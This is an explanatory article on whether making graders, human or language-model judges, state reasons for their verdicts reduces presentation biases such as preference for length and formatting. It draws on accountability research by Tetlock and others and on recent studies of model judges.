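# Requiring graders to justify their verdicts: effects on bias

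## What a justification requirement is and what it is meant to correct

A justification requirement is a rule that a grader must state reasons for a verdict, whether or not anyone will question those reasons. The grader may be a person or an AI model, and may score a single answer or pick the better of two. People who impose such a rule usually hope it will make graders check whether an answer is right and pay less attention to how it looks.

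*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the task is to find how many fruits he has in all. One answer, in two lines of plain text, correctly works out that 45% of 200 is 90, so George has 290 pears and 490 fruits. The other answer is longer, with a header over each step, typeset equations and a box around the final figure, and it expresses no doubt. Its total of 290 is wrong because it treats the 90 extra pears as all the pears.

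The substance of an answer is whatever makes it correct or useful, in this case the arithmetic. Presentation covers length, formatting, fluency, tone and apparent authorship. Psychologists have named two ways presentation can affect a verdict on substance. In the halo effect, a good impression of one quality raises a grader's ratings of unrelated qualities, so the grader rates an answer with neat equations as more accurate. In the dilution effect, irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. The headers and labels are irrelevant to how many pears George has, but they surround the one line that determines the answer and may lead a grader to give it less weight.

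A model judge is a language model that scores or compares answers (researchers often write "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model). Yin and colleagues tested three model judges on pairs like the fruit sum, and the judges picked the plain correct answer in 91 to 98% of them. When the wrong answer included invented academic citations, the judges picked the correct one in only 51 to 79% of pairs.

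Human graders can be biased too. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied votes on LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers side by side. On mathematics questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, voters still named a winner in 56% of cases, so they were deciding on something other than the result. Length is an obvious candidate. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive human votes. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), where people and model judges saw the same comparisons, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the models 64.9%. These length figures don't prove a bias, since a longer answer is sometimes more complete and deserves to win.

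Grading errors of this kind matter more because developers and customers use the grades to compare AI systems. A ranking made from votes measures what voters prefer, which, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) points out, is different from factual accuracy. Developers also use grades in training. A reward model, typically a language model with its text output replaced by a single score (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026), stands in for the human grader, and training pushes the new system towards whatever scores well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and model judges favour jargon and vague statements more than people do. Training on such scores rewards a system for writing that way.

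### Audience, written reasons and step-by-step thinking

Requiring graders to explain their verdicts can introduce someone who may question them, produce a written text, and slow their thinking. Discussions of this remedy for bias often treat the three effects as one, although each can occur without the others.

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to someone else. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues had people grade their own essays while expecting to explain, justify and defend the grades to another person. This expectation alone can change how someone grades, before they give any justification. Most of the evidence from humans concerns this expectation. A systematic review by Aleksovska et al. (2019) covered 266 experiments from 211 studies published up to 2016.

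People can also write reasons that are not meant for a reader. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), students rated strawberry jams, some of them after analysing why they felt as they did. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe a classroom version in which the experimenter discards the sheets of reasons and the participants then rate the jams anonymously, so nobody will hold them to what they wrote. People can also think step by step without a reader or paper, as when they redo the fruit sum in their heads.

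Many experiments test several parts of a justification requirement at once. *Effects of Rater Accountability* describes a study in which 247 students rated the performance of four simulated subordinates. Those who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing were more accurate. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to impose that exact rule, but it leaves open whether accuracy improved because students answered to the experimenter or because they wrote down their reasons. That distinction matters to anyone who wants to require only one of the two.

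Model judges are usually asked to give reasons without being held accountable for them. They are typically told to reason step by step and then give a score, and the reasoning they write before the verdict is called the chain-of-thought. Each word a model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain-of-thought can alter the verdict, somewhat as thinking can in a person. But the model has no reputation to protect. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides an accountability relationship into a duty to give reasons, a debate in which the audience can ask questions and pass judgment, and consequences for the person who answered. A grading prompt normally supplies only the duty to give reasons. A developer can add a sentence saying that an expert will review the verdict, but unless someone does review it and the review has consequences, the audience exists only as text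 in the prompt. Findings about people who expect to be questioned are therefore only hypotheses about model judges, and each needs its own test.

The chain-of-thought can also be hidden. Yin and colleagues told their judges to output only their choice, without explanation, but left each model's default reasoning capabilities in place. A judge in that setting may reason at length without stating any reasons, so a comparison between "with explanation" and "without explanation" may compare two judges that both reasoned.

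### Choices in designing a requirement

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers reduce accountability to the question of who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Anyone who writes a justification requirement for graders makes four choices that answer this question, often without noticing.

Justification requirements differ in who reads the reasons. The reader may be a colleague, a supervisor, the person who wrote the answer, or nobody, and the grader may or may not know what that reader thinks. A marker who knows that the head of department likes well-laid-out work can easily write an acceptable justification for the 290 answer. If the marker doesn't know what the reader likes, he or she has to prepare for any objection, including that the sum is wrong. Looking for objections to one's own view before an audience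 can raise them is called preemptive self-criticism, and it is the main way accountability is supposed to improve judgment.

Justification requirements also differ in when the grader learns of them. Learning of the requirement before reading the answers can affect how closely the grader reads them. A grader who learns of it only after reaching a verdict already has a position, and the easiest response is to defend it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose research programme supplies much of the evidence on this subject, said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" helps when people also respect that audience. He said most other forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

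The requirement must also specify what the grader is accountable for. Process accountability covers how the grader reached the verdict, and outcome accountability covers whether the verdict proved right. For the fruit sum, a process check would establish whether the grader had reworked the calculation, and an outcome check would compare the verdict with the known answer of 490. Outcome checks need an answer key or a later event that settles the matter. Much grading is done because no such key exists, which leaves only a process check. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can become a ritual in which graders put their effort into looking rigorous.

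Finally, graders can give their reasons before or after the verdict. A model judge's reasons can influence its score only if the model writes them first; otherwise they can at most describe it. For human graders, the order on the form may not show which came first, because a marker can decide on a grade at a glance and then fill in the "reasons" box above it. In either order, it is uncertain whether the reasons are faithful, that is, whether they name the factors that produced the verdict. For example, a grader swayed by the boxed equations can sincerely write "clear and accurate working".

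Even if each choice had only two settings, the phrase "graders must explain their verdicts" could describe 16 different requirements. Some of the disagreement between experiments comes from using the same phrase for different requirements.

### Measuring an effect on bias

To find out whether a requirement reduces bias, a researcher needs pairs of answers that are equal in substance and differ in one feature of presentation. An unbiased grader should call such a pair a tie, or, if ties are not on offer, should choose each version about equally often. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compares model judges on pairs of this kind with a signed bias score:

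b = P(prefers the answer with the feature) − P(prefers the other)

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when the grader favours the feature, negative when the grader penalises it, and zero when the grader does neither.

Suppose a grader sees 50 pairs in which one version has headings and bullet points and the other gives the same content as plain prose. The grader prefers the formatted version 42 times and the plain version 4 times, and declares 4 ties. The score is then b = 42/50 − 4/50 = 0.84 − 0.08 = 0.76. Ties count in the denominator but favour neither side, so a grader who turns formatted wins into ties lowers the score. With only 50 pairs, the standard error of b is the square root of (0.84 + 0.08 − 0.76²)/50, or about 0.08, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.60 to 0.92. If the score fell to 0.70 on another 50 pairs under a justification requirement, that would be very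 little evidence that the requirement had an effect.

If the formatted answer in each pair always comes first, a preference for the first position will look like a preference for formatting, so graders should see every pair in both orders. The two versions also may not be equally good, since headings can make a text easier to use. Soumik and one other person chose between the versions in 30 pairs. They preferred the formatted one 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges preferred it in 73 to 97% of the same pairs. Two annotators are very few, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the models were responding to more than readability.

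Pairs of equally good answers measure a grader's bias but not its ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A grader who calls every pair a tie has a bias score of zero and is useless. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) came close to this result in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, where they gave model judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and other signs of sourcing. The unwanted preference disappeared, but under the strictest prompt, which they meant as a stress test, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer in only 2% of pairs where human annotators had confirmed a moderate difference in quality. It called nearly all the others ties.

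Accuracy alone can make a biased grader look competent. If the longer answer is correct in 70 of 100 test pairs, a grader who always picks the longer answer scores 70%. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this bias as accuracy on pairs where the correct answer is longer minus accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. For this grader, the difference is 100% − 0%, the largest possible. The paper shows the same effect in real judges, with informativeness in place of length. They were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when that share rose to half.

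Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models judged answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached to the answer. The explanation belonged to the answer being judged, so the study tested presentation, not a justification requirement. With explanations attached, the judges rejected 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, but overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because they also rejected fewer of the right ones.

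Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates two things that may have changed, how well the grader tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily it rejects answers. Let W be the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects and C the share of correct answers that it rejects, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then d′ = z(W) − z(C) measures the first and c = ½[z(W) + z(C)] measures the second. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, c moved clearly towards acceptance, while d′ showed no clear change on average. Tetlock and Mellers apply the same distinction to people, using the example of equally skilled forecasters who differ only in how much evidence they demand before they call a country a nuclear proliferator. The distinction matters for justification requirements because a marker who has to defend every pass may simply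 start failing more answers, and will then catch more wrong ones without having become any better at spotting them.

Asking a grader to reason step by step can affect its bias and its accuracy differently. Soumik's baseline prompt already asked for some reasoning with the verdict, and a stricter version required a full analysis before it. Under the stricter version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias towards formatting fell from 0.76 to 0.60, while its agreement with human preferences hardly changed (66.0% to 66.2%). GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of deliberately deceptive pairs rose from 73.4% to 76.4%, and its bias towards longer answers on the equal pairs went from −0.04 to +0.26.

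## Expecting to justify a verdict makes people examine evidence harder

To explain preemptive self-criticism, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, assume that people are "cognitive misers", who prefer to make up their minds quickly and with little work. When people don't know what their audience thinks, they can't take the easiest option, which is to agree with it. They try to anticipate objections instead, which requires considering the evidence against the view they are leaning towards. A marker who likes the boxed answer to the fruit sum, and expects a colleague to ask about it, has to explain away the 490 in the plain answer. Once people take conflicting evidence seriously, their first impression affects the verdict less.

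The process can break down at any point. A marker may prepare for the wrong question, or may notice the conflicting totals and invent an excuse to ignore them. A lazy marker may also take a middle position and say that both answers have their strengths, which looks like open-mindedness. Verdicts alone can't show which of these happened, so Tetlock and his co-workers also asked people to write down their thoughts and scored how those thoughts fitted together.

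### Integrative complexity

The score is called integrative complexity and runs from 1 to 7. It combines differentiation, which is how many distinct considerations a person takes into account, with integration, which is how the person connects them. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate it with comments on capital punishment. A comment scores 1 if the person calls the practice barbaric and can't understand how anyone could disagree. It scores 3 if the person wants the ultimate penalty for some crimes but worries about executing an innocent person, because the person raises two considerations without connecting them. It scores 5 if the person explains why victims and criminals see the matter differently and then supports the penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is certain. A score of 7 requires an account of complex trade-offs, and no participant reached it.

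In the same experiment, 325 people gave their views on capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some learned that their answers would stay anonymous and go to researchers at another institution. Others expected to justify their opinions in a taped conversation with another participant, whose views they did not know. Among those who had five minutes to write down their thoughts before taking a position, the anonymous group averaged 1.56 and the accountable group 2.05. Groups that knew the other participant's politics averaged 1.66 and 1.76, so not knowing the audience's views mattered.

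On a seven-point attitude scale with a midpoint of 4, the accountable group averaged 4.68 and the anonymous group 4.80, so the accountable group had not simply moved to the middle. But the gain in complexity was modest. A score of 2 lies between a one-sided comment and one that mentions two considerations, so even the accountable participants were, on average, far from weighing one consideration against another.

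Integrative complexity measures how a person's thinking is structured, not whether the conclusion is right. A marker could write that the longer answer is clearer but the shorter one more direct, score 3 for complexity, and still choose 290. To show that accountability improves judgment, an experiment also needs a task with a known bias or a known answer.

### Three experiments on bias

The first of three experiments by Tetlock in the 1980s, published in 1983, tested primacy, the tendency to give early evidence more weight than later evidence. Participants read evidence from a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their judgment were more inclined to see guilt if the incriminating evidence came first. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) report in *Accountability* that expecting to justify the judgment eliminated this effect and also improved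 recall of the evidence. The better recall suggests that people had read more carefully, since someone who only wanted to sound balanced would not have needed to remember more. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's theory, the benefit depended on when participants learned that they would have to justify themselves. A neat first page can similarly affect how a marker reads the rest of a student's work.

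The 1985 experiment dealt with overattribution, the tendency to conclude that an essay's writer believes what it argues, even when the reader knows that somebody else assigned the position. Participants who expected to justify their impression of the writer made more allowance for the assignment. Graders swayed by formatting make a similar mistake, since they too have good reason to discount what the text suggests but tend not to.

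Tetlock and colleagues note that, by contrast, overattribution gets worse when people expect only to pass on an impression to someone who knows nothing about the matter. This matters for justification requirements because a grader who writes comments for a reader who can't challenge them is closer to passing on an impression than to defending one.

Later experiments qualified the 1985 result. In *Judgeability Concerns*, Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999) told 80 students about a person who had been obliged to write an essay against euthanasia or against the closing of coal mines, but did not show them the essay. The students could decline to judge the person by circling the midpoint of the scale. When the researchers had described the task in terms that suited the topic, such as personality for euthanasia, only 10% of the students who did not expect to justify their answers declined.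 Among those who expected to justify them to a research director, 50 to 60% declined, having noticed how little information they had.

The results were different in another of these experiments, in which 40 students read a strong essay against euthanasia that they knew the writer had been obliged to produce. Half were told it came from a psychology seminar and searched it for defence mechanisms. The rest were told it came from a linguistics seminar and searched it for figures of speech. All then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 1 (completely against euthanasia) to 9 (not at all against). In the linguistics version, accountability made the students more cautious, raising their average estimate from 2.7 to 3.9. In the psychology version it made no reliable difference (2.4 without accountability, 2.1 with it). Corneille and colleagues argue that the psychology setting made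 the essay seem a fair basis for a judgment, because people regard personality as a sensible explanation of views on euthanasia.

With only ten students in each group, the exact figures are unreliable. The explanation is still worrying for grading. Accountability made people hold back when they had no evidence to cite, but a strong text that seemed relevant gave them material for a justification. A long wrong answer with headers and equations gives a marker plenty of such material.

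The murder case and the essay task had no correct answers against which to mark participants, but the task in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) did. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire, then predicted those people's other answers and stated how confident they were. People are overconfident in such a task when they are right less often than their stated confidence implies, for example when only 70% of the predictions they call 90% certain are correct. Accountable participants predicted more accurately, and their confidence was closer to their success rate. Their thoughts also scored higher on integrative complexity, and in the statistical analysis this accounted for both improvements.

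Greater motivation alone probably doesn't explain the result. Tetlock and colleagues note evidence that making a judgment more important to people increases overconfidence, whereas accountability reduces it. People who try harder may collect more reasons for the view they already hold, but they have to collect some reasons against it if they expect questions.

The gain in accuracy is less certain than the rest of the finding. Ruscio (2000) tested 112 people on clinical predictions, which, like personality predictions, require the judge to combine several pieces of information about a stranger. Accountability improved their confidence judgments under some conditions but was unrelated to the accuracy of their predictions. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 1996 experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates in which accountability brought probability estimates closer to the facts. Requiring justifications might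 therefore help an employer's graders recognize when they are guessing without making their verdicts more accurate. That would still be useful, because the employer could send the doubtful cases to someone else.

The early experiments also favoured accountability because, as Tetlock and Boettger point out, they all used problems in which more complex thinking was likely to help. People who consider more information are less likely to overlook something relevant, such as later testimony in a trial or the fact that somebody assigned the essay they are reading. When much of the information is irrelevant, considering more of it can make a judgment worse, as Tetlock and Boettger's experiment on the dilution effect showed.

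### Which component of accountability does the work

People who expect to justify a verdict usually also expect someone to know that they gave it and to form an opinion of them. Sedikides and colleagues tried to separate these expectations in four experiments on students who graded their own essays. People tend to grade their own work generously, so the bias under study was inflated grades.

In the first experiment, 77 students wrote a page on whether the United States should explore Mars and graded it for qualities such as clarity and logic. Half expected to defend their grades in a ten-minute conversation with Chris Becker, described as a prize-winning doctoral student in logic and English composition. They gave themselves an average of 6.31 on a nine-point scale, against 6.82 for students whose grades were anonymous. The second experiment, with 82 students, tested whether Becker's prestige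 caused the difference by telling some of them that Becker was still in high school. Students graded themselves lower when Becker was described as an expert (8.25 against 8.93 on an eleven-point scale), but expecting to defend their grades lowered them under both descriptions, from 9.43 to 7.71 on average.

The third experiment, with 150 students, added a group who had to justify their grades in writing to Becker, who would scrutinise what they wrote without learning who they were. These students gave themselves 7.94, which did not differ reliably from the 8.27 of students who did not have to justify their grades. Students who had to defend their grades under their own names gave themselves 7.21. Sedikides and colleagues conclude that accountability worked because it made people identifiable.

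If that is right, a form that collects reasons from anonymous graders leaves out the most important component. However, the two groups differed in more than anonymity. The anonymous students expected to write, while the named students expected to talk, and having to answer follow-up questions in person may have its own effect. The anonymous students were also less likely to think they would have to defend their grades, with 28 of 49 saying so afterwards, compared with 40 of 45 named students. The researchers adjusted for this belief and still found a difference between the conditions, but a yes-or-no question is a crude measure of how accountable somebody feels.

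In the fourth experiment, 115 students learned either that Becker was highly judgmental and would examine every sentence, or that Becker would form no impression. Accountable students gave themselves 6.37 if they expected the judgmental Becker and 7.78 if they expected the other. Students who expected the judgmental Becker to read their work but did not have to defend anything gave themselves 8.08. So it took both a duty to explain and a judgmental reader to lower the scores by much.

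Students who expected the judgmental Becker also reported thinking more about their weaknesses as writers, 4.47 versus 3.65 on a seven-point scale. This fits preemptive self-criticism, because a person who expects attack looks for weak spots. But the students answered these questions after grading their essays, so the low grades may have prompted those thoughts.

None of the four experiments compared the students' grades with an independent assessment of the essays. The accountable students graded less generously, but perhaps not more accurately, and some may only have wanted to avoid looking conceited. In signal detection terms, they may have raised their threshold for a good grade without getting better at telling good work from bad. Someone marking other people's answers has no such reason to be modest. The search for faults might carry over to such marking, but it helps only if the marker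 finds serious errors, such as a wrong total, before trivial ones, such as bad spacing.

### When people can be expected to think open-mindedly

By the end of the 1990s, many experiments had found that accountability helped, but many others had found that it did not. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, organizing it around four questions: how different rules of accountability affect thoughts, feelings and actions; when accountability weakens, has no effect on or amplifies cognitive biases; whether it changes how people think or only what they say they think; and what goals accountable people pursue.

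Whether people change their thinking or only their statements matters a great deal for grading, because a grader's note that "I checked the calculation" is useful to the employer only if the grader checked it. The recall result from the murder case is evidence of a change in thinking, and so is the greater complexity of the thoughts people wrote before they took a position. The lower grades in the essay experiments could reflect either. The goals of accountable people matter for a similar reason, since a marker who wants to be right will prepare differently from one who wants to get through the conversation without embarrassment.

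Lerner and Tetlock expect self-critical, effortful thought mainly when people learn, before they form any opinion, that they are accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should care about accuracy, and should care more about how people reached their judgment than about how it turned out. It should also be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask for a justification.

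Each condition rules out an easier way to respond. If the audience knows nothing about percentages, a marker can defend the 290 answer by praising its clear steps. If the audience has no good reason to ask, the marker may resent the questions and put little effort into answering them. The conditions are also hard to meet together. A head of department who spot-checks grades might be well informed and entitled to ask, but the staff usually know what that person likes. An outside examiner whose tastes are unfamiliar comes closer to meeting all the conditions, provided the markers hear about the examiner before they start marking.

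Few experiments vary all the conditions at once, so the list is better seen as describing a favourable case than as a set of proven requirements. In Tetlock's 1989 experiment, for instance, participants showed more complex thinking even though their audience was another participant with no special expertise.

### Biases of effort and biases of information

Even an ideal audience can only help with errors that harder thinking would correct. Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, built a theory on this limit. In her theory, strategic biases arise because people trade effort against benefits such as accuracy, speed and a verdict they can defend. Accountability makes effort more worthwhile, so it should reduce these biases. Data-related biases come from how people use the information in front of them or in their memory. Accountability doesn't change what people know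 or remember, so Kennedy expected these biases to remain.

She tested one bias of each kind on business students and professional auditors. The strategic bias was recency, the tendency to give the latest evidence too much weight. The data-related bias was the curse of knowledge, in which people who know how something turned out find it hard to judge as if they didn't. Accountability eliminated recency among the students but did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either group.

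The auditors showed no recency effect to begin with, so accountability had nothing to correct. Kennedy suggests that they brought careful habits from a profession where others routinely check their work. Training or experience might explain this result equally well. Either way, a new justification requirement may do less for experienced examiners than one would expect from an experiment on students.

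A preference for polished answers can fall into either of Kennedy's categories, depending on what the grader is able to check. Anyone who can work out 45% of 200 can find the error in the fruit sum in under a minute. If such a grader chooses 290 because the answer looks professional, they haven't made enough effort, and expecting a colleague's questions should help. But suppose two answers disagree about a drug's side effects, and the better-written one is wrong. A grader with no medical training and no reference book can't tell which is right, however carefully they reread both. Fluency may be the only difference they can see, and having to justify the verdict doesn't give them the medical knowledge they lack.

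Whether an error is a knowledge problem also depends on the grader's working conditions. With a search engine and twenty minutes, the same grader might find the drug's official leaflet and settle the question, and expecting an interview would give them a reason to look it up. If they had only two minutes per answer, extra effort would again not correct the error. Kennedy's distinction therefore can't be applied to a topic as a whole, because how much extra effort can achieve depends on the time and tools graders have.

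Some LMArena voters who picked a wrong answer in mathematics may have been unable to solve the problem, and others may not have tried. Ordinary voting data do not distinguish the two groups, but asking the voters to solve the problem afterwards would help to do so.

An experiment could test the prediction more directly by giving graders pairs of answers in which the polished one is wrong and the plain one is right. Graders could find the error with the resources they have in half the pairs, but not in the other half. Suppose that, without accountability, graders choose the polished answer in 30% of both kinds of pair. If Kennedy's distinction holds for grading, accountability might cut that to 15% for the checkable pairs and leave it near 30% for the others. A similar fall in both would suggest a cause other than better checking, such as a general suspicion of polish, which would make graders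 less accurate when the polished answer is correct.

Some graders would not consider their preference for good layout an error. They may believe that layout deserves credit even when the task is to judge correctness, and they could sincerely defend that view to a colleague. More effort or knowledge of the subject won't change their verdict, so they need instructions on what the grade is for.

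## Reason-giving can add weight to irrelevant features

The preemptive self-criticism that reduced bias in earlier experiments can also increase it by leading people to give irrelevant information more weight. Tetlock and Boettger tested this on the dilution effect, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley had demonstrated in 1981. Participants in the 1981 research drew strong conclusions about a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, then moderated them when they learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept.

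### Predicting grades and child abuse

Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade point average of a student named Robert, where 3.0 was about average for the university. The participants also predicted how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, was a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11 where 6 meant as likely as anyone else. They had five minutes to write down their thoughts about each person before predicting.

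The researchers promised half the participants complete confidentiality. The other half learned, before seeing any evidence, that they would have to discuss in a taped interview how they had formed their impressions. These participants also didn't know what the interviewers thought of Robert or David, so the experiment met two of the main conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock expect accountability to help.

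There were four versions of the evidence:

- **Diagnostic facts only.** These facts help to predict the outcome. Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. David either had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem, or wanted to adopt a second child and did volunteer work at a school.
- **Diagnostic and irrelevant facts.** Participants also read, for example, that Robert played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, or that David had an IQ of 110 and liked telling jokes.
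- **Contradictory facts.** Some of the additional facts pointed the other way. The Robert who studied 31 hours a week found most of his courses boring.
- **Further supporting facts.** The additional facts pointed the same way. The Robert who studied 31 hours a week found his courses extremely interesting.

In a preliminary test, at least 80% of students had rated each irrelevant fact as having no predictive value. Another group confirmed that the facts didn't suggest an average student or patient, so the facts didn't justify a prediction near the middle. Participants also had explicit permission to ignore information they found useless.

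The table shows how far the average prediction lay from the midpoint (3.0 for Robert, 6 for David), in whichever direction the evidence pointed.

| Evidence | Robert, not accountable | Robert, accountable | David, not accountable | David, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With contradictory facts | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
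| With further supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts moved predictions about 40% of the way back to the midpoint when participants were not accountable, and more than 80% of the way when they were. Accountable participants treated Robert's tennis playing and cheerfulness almost as if they were real evidence against the prediction, since their estimates were nearly as moderate as those of people who had read contradictory facts.

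Accountability made people use more of whatever they had read, whether or not it was useful. The results don't fit the simpler explanation that people who expect an interview avoid extreme answers because these are harder to defend. A general fear of extremes should have made accountable people more moderate whatever evidence they saw. But when they saw only diagnostic facts, their predictions were no more moderate than other people's, and when they had further supporting facts, their predictions were more extreme, clearly so for David.

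The participants' written thoughts suggest how this happened. Among those who read irrelevant facts about Robert, the integrative complexity of these thoughts averaged 2.10 with accountability and 1.50 without it. Among those who knew only his study hours, accountability made no difference (1.35 and 1.40), presumably because they had little to think about. In the groups that read irrelevant facts, people with more complex thoughts made more moderate predictions.

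Complexity seems to account for only part of the effect. When Tetlock and Boettger held complexity constant, the correlation in these groups between being accountable and making extreme predictions shrank from −0.36 to −0.21 for Robert and from −0.35 to −0.23 for David. They call the support for this mechanism moderate at most.

Participants' thoughts show them working hard to find meaning in trivia. One inferred from Robert's cheerfulness that he was superficial and therefore a poor student. Another decided that someone who had never dated the same person for more than two months must be emotionally unstable. A third thought Robert's occasional sport showed energy, which would help his grades. A marker preparing to explain a grade could similarly reason that a student who lays out equations carefully probably understands percentages.

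### What extra weight does to a grade

A weighted average shows how this could affect a grade. Suppose a wrong answer scores 2 out of 10 on substance and 9 on each of three presentation cues, such as length, formatting and tone. Substance has a weight of 1 and each cue has a weight of w, so the grade is

(2 + 3 × 9w) / (1 + 3w)

If w is 0.1, the grade is 4.7/1.3, or about 3.6. If having to give reasons makes the grader take each cue more seriously and raises w to 0.3, the grade is 10.1/1.9, or about 5.3. The grade has risen from a clear fail to a middling mark, even though the answer is just as wrong and the grader still gives substance more weight than all three cues together.

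Suppose a correct but plain answer scores 9 on substance and 3 on each cue. As w rises from 0.1 to 0.3, its grade falls from about 7.6 to 6.2, and its lead over the wrong answer shrinks from 4 points to less than 1. The wrong answer gets a higher grade than the correct one once w passes 0.39.

The scores and weights in this example are invented, but the results for Robert and David allow a rough comparison. If people average the evidence and treat irrelevant facts as neutral, the shrinkage in the table shows how much weight those facts received. The four irrelevant facts together had 0.6 to 0.8 times the weight of the diagnostic evidence without accountability, and more than four times its weight with accountability. The higher figure is imprecise because it comes from dividing by a very small average. Also, participants who saw instability in Robert's love life were not treating that fact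 as neutral. Even so, the increase is much larger than the one in the example.

Tetlock and Boettger also did not test whether their result applies to presentation. Their irrelevant facts were neutral and pulled predictions towards the middle, whereas good presentation is flattering, so giving it more weight would raise grades. It seems reasonable that people who give more weight to facts about tennis would also give more weight to neat equations, but graders may be more suspicious of polish, especially if they know it can mislead them.

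Accountability can also increase the weight of substance. If that weight triples along with the weight of each cue, the wrong answer still gets 3.6, because only the ratio between them matters. Having to give reasons therefore favours substance when it leads graders to find more evidence about correctness, which they can do in a long proof with many checkable steps. In the fruit sum, by contrast, one line determines the answer, and almost everything else a diligent marker could comment on is presentation.

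The calculation applies to holistic grades, where the grader forms one overall impression from everything in the answer. Some graders don't average features this way. A marker who fails every answer with a wrong total will give the boxed 290 the same grade no matter how many strengths he or she has to list.

### Where extra dilution fails to appear

The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) lists greater distraction by weak evidence among the harmful effects that accountability sometimes has. But according to *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006), earlier studies of auditors found that irrelevant evidence diluted their judgments and that accountability did not change the size of the dilution. As with Kennedy's auditors, the reason may be that auditors are used to having their work checked.

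Psychologists also disagree about whether the students made an error. People seldom mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so a participant could reasonably assume that the researchers had included Robert's tennis for a reason. A participant who expected the same researchers to ask questions would have even more reason to use that detail. Tetlock and Boettger raised this possibility themselves.

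In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), Igou and Bless reproduced the dilution effect, except when they gave participants reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier reanalysed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007) and found weak support, if any, for the conversational explanation. After an exchange with Igou, Kemmelmeier still concluded in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened* that conversational norms do not cause the effect.

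The dispute affects how far the result applies to grading. The employer doesn't choose the headers in an answer, so a marker has less reason than Tetlock and Boettger's participants to assume that the headers matter. If the conversational explanation is right, extra dilution might be weaker in grading, unless the grading form suggests that presentation is relevant. A box labelled "comments on structure" would suggest this, even if the employer wanted the grade to depend only on correctness.

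Tetlock and Boettger also expected dilution to disappear when information is so remote that nobody can connect it to the judgment, such as information about methane storms on Jupiter. Presentation is rarely that remote. Students who understand a problem often set it out clearly, so graders can easily connect layout with correctness, even when a particular answer is an exception.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

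People who must justify a choice may also pick the option they can best argue for, even if the argument has little to do with the option's merits. Simonson studied this in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) using the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

In one of the choices, a six-pack of beer cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, while another cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. Which is better depends on how much a buyer cares about quality. Simonson added a third beer, which for some participants cost $3.10 and also had a rating of 75. The $2.80 beer is clearly better than this one, because it offers the same quality for less money. That is irrelevant to whether the $2.80 beer is better than the $1.90 beer, but it gives a buyer something to say in favour of the $2.80 beer.

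Simonson gave such choices to 372 students and promised half of them confidentiality. The others put their names on the questionnaire and learned that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for justifications. In the confidential group, 67% chose the $2.80 beer when the third beer made it look good, against 57% when the third beer made the $1.90 beer look good instead. Among those who might have to justify their choices, the figures were 87% and 53%. Across the beers and cars in the study, the effect was about 17 percentage points larger in this second group. A pilot study with 147 students had also found a stronger effect when students might have to justify their choices.

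Simonson's explanation is that people who don't know their audience's tastes look for an argument that doesn't depend on those tastes. Classmates may disagree about how much quality is worth, but they can all agree that $2.80 is less than $3.10. In a separate study, 100 students judged that choosing an option would be easier to justify and attract less criticism if a clearly inferior one was beside it.

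In another study, students thought aloud as they chose. One had rated a supermarket's distance as far more important than its variety, and at first chose the nearest one. The student then switched to a more distant supermarket after noticing that it was better than a third in both distance and variety. Nobody had asked for a justification in advance, so people may find such arguments persuasive even when they are only explaining a choice to themselves.

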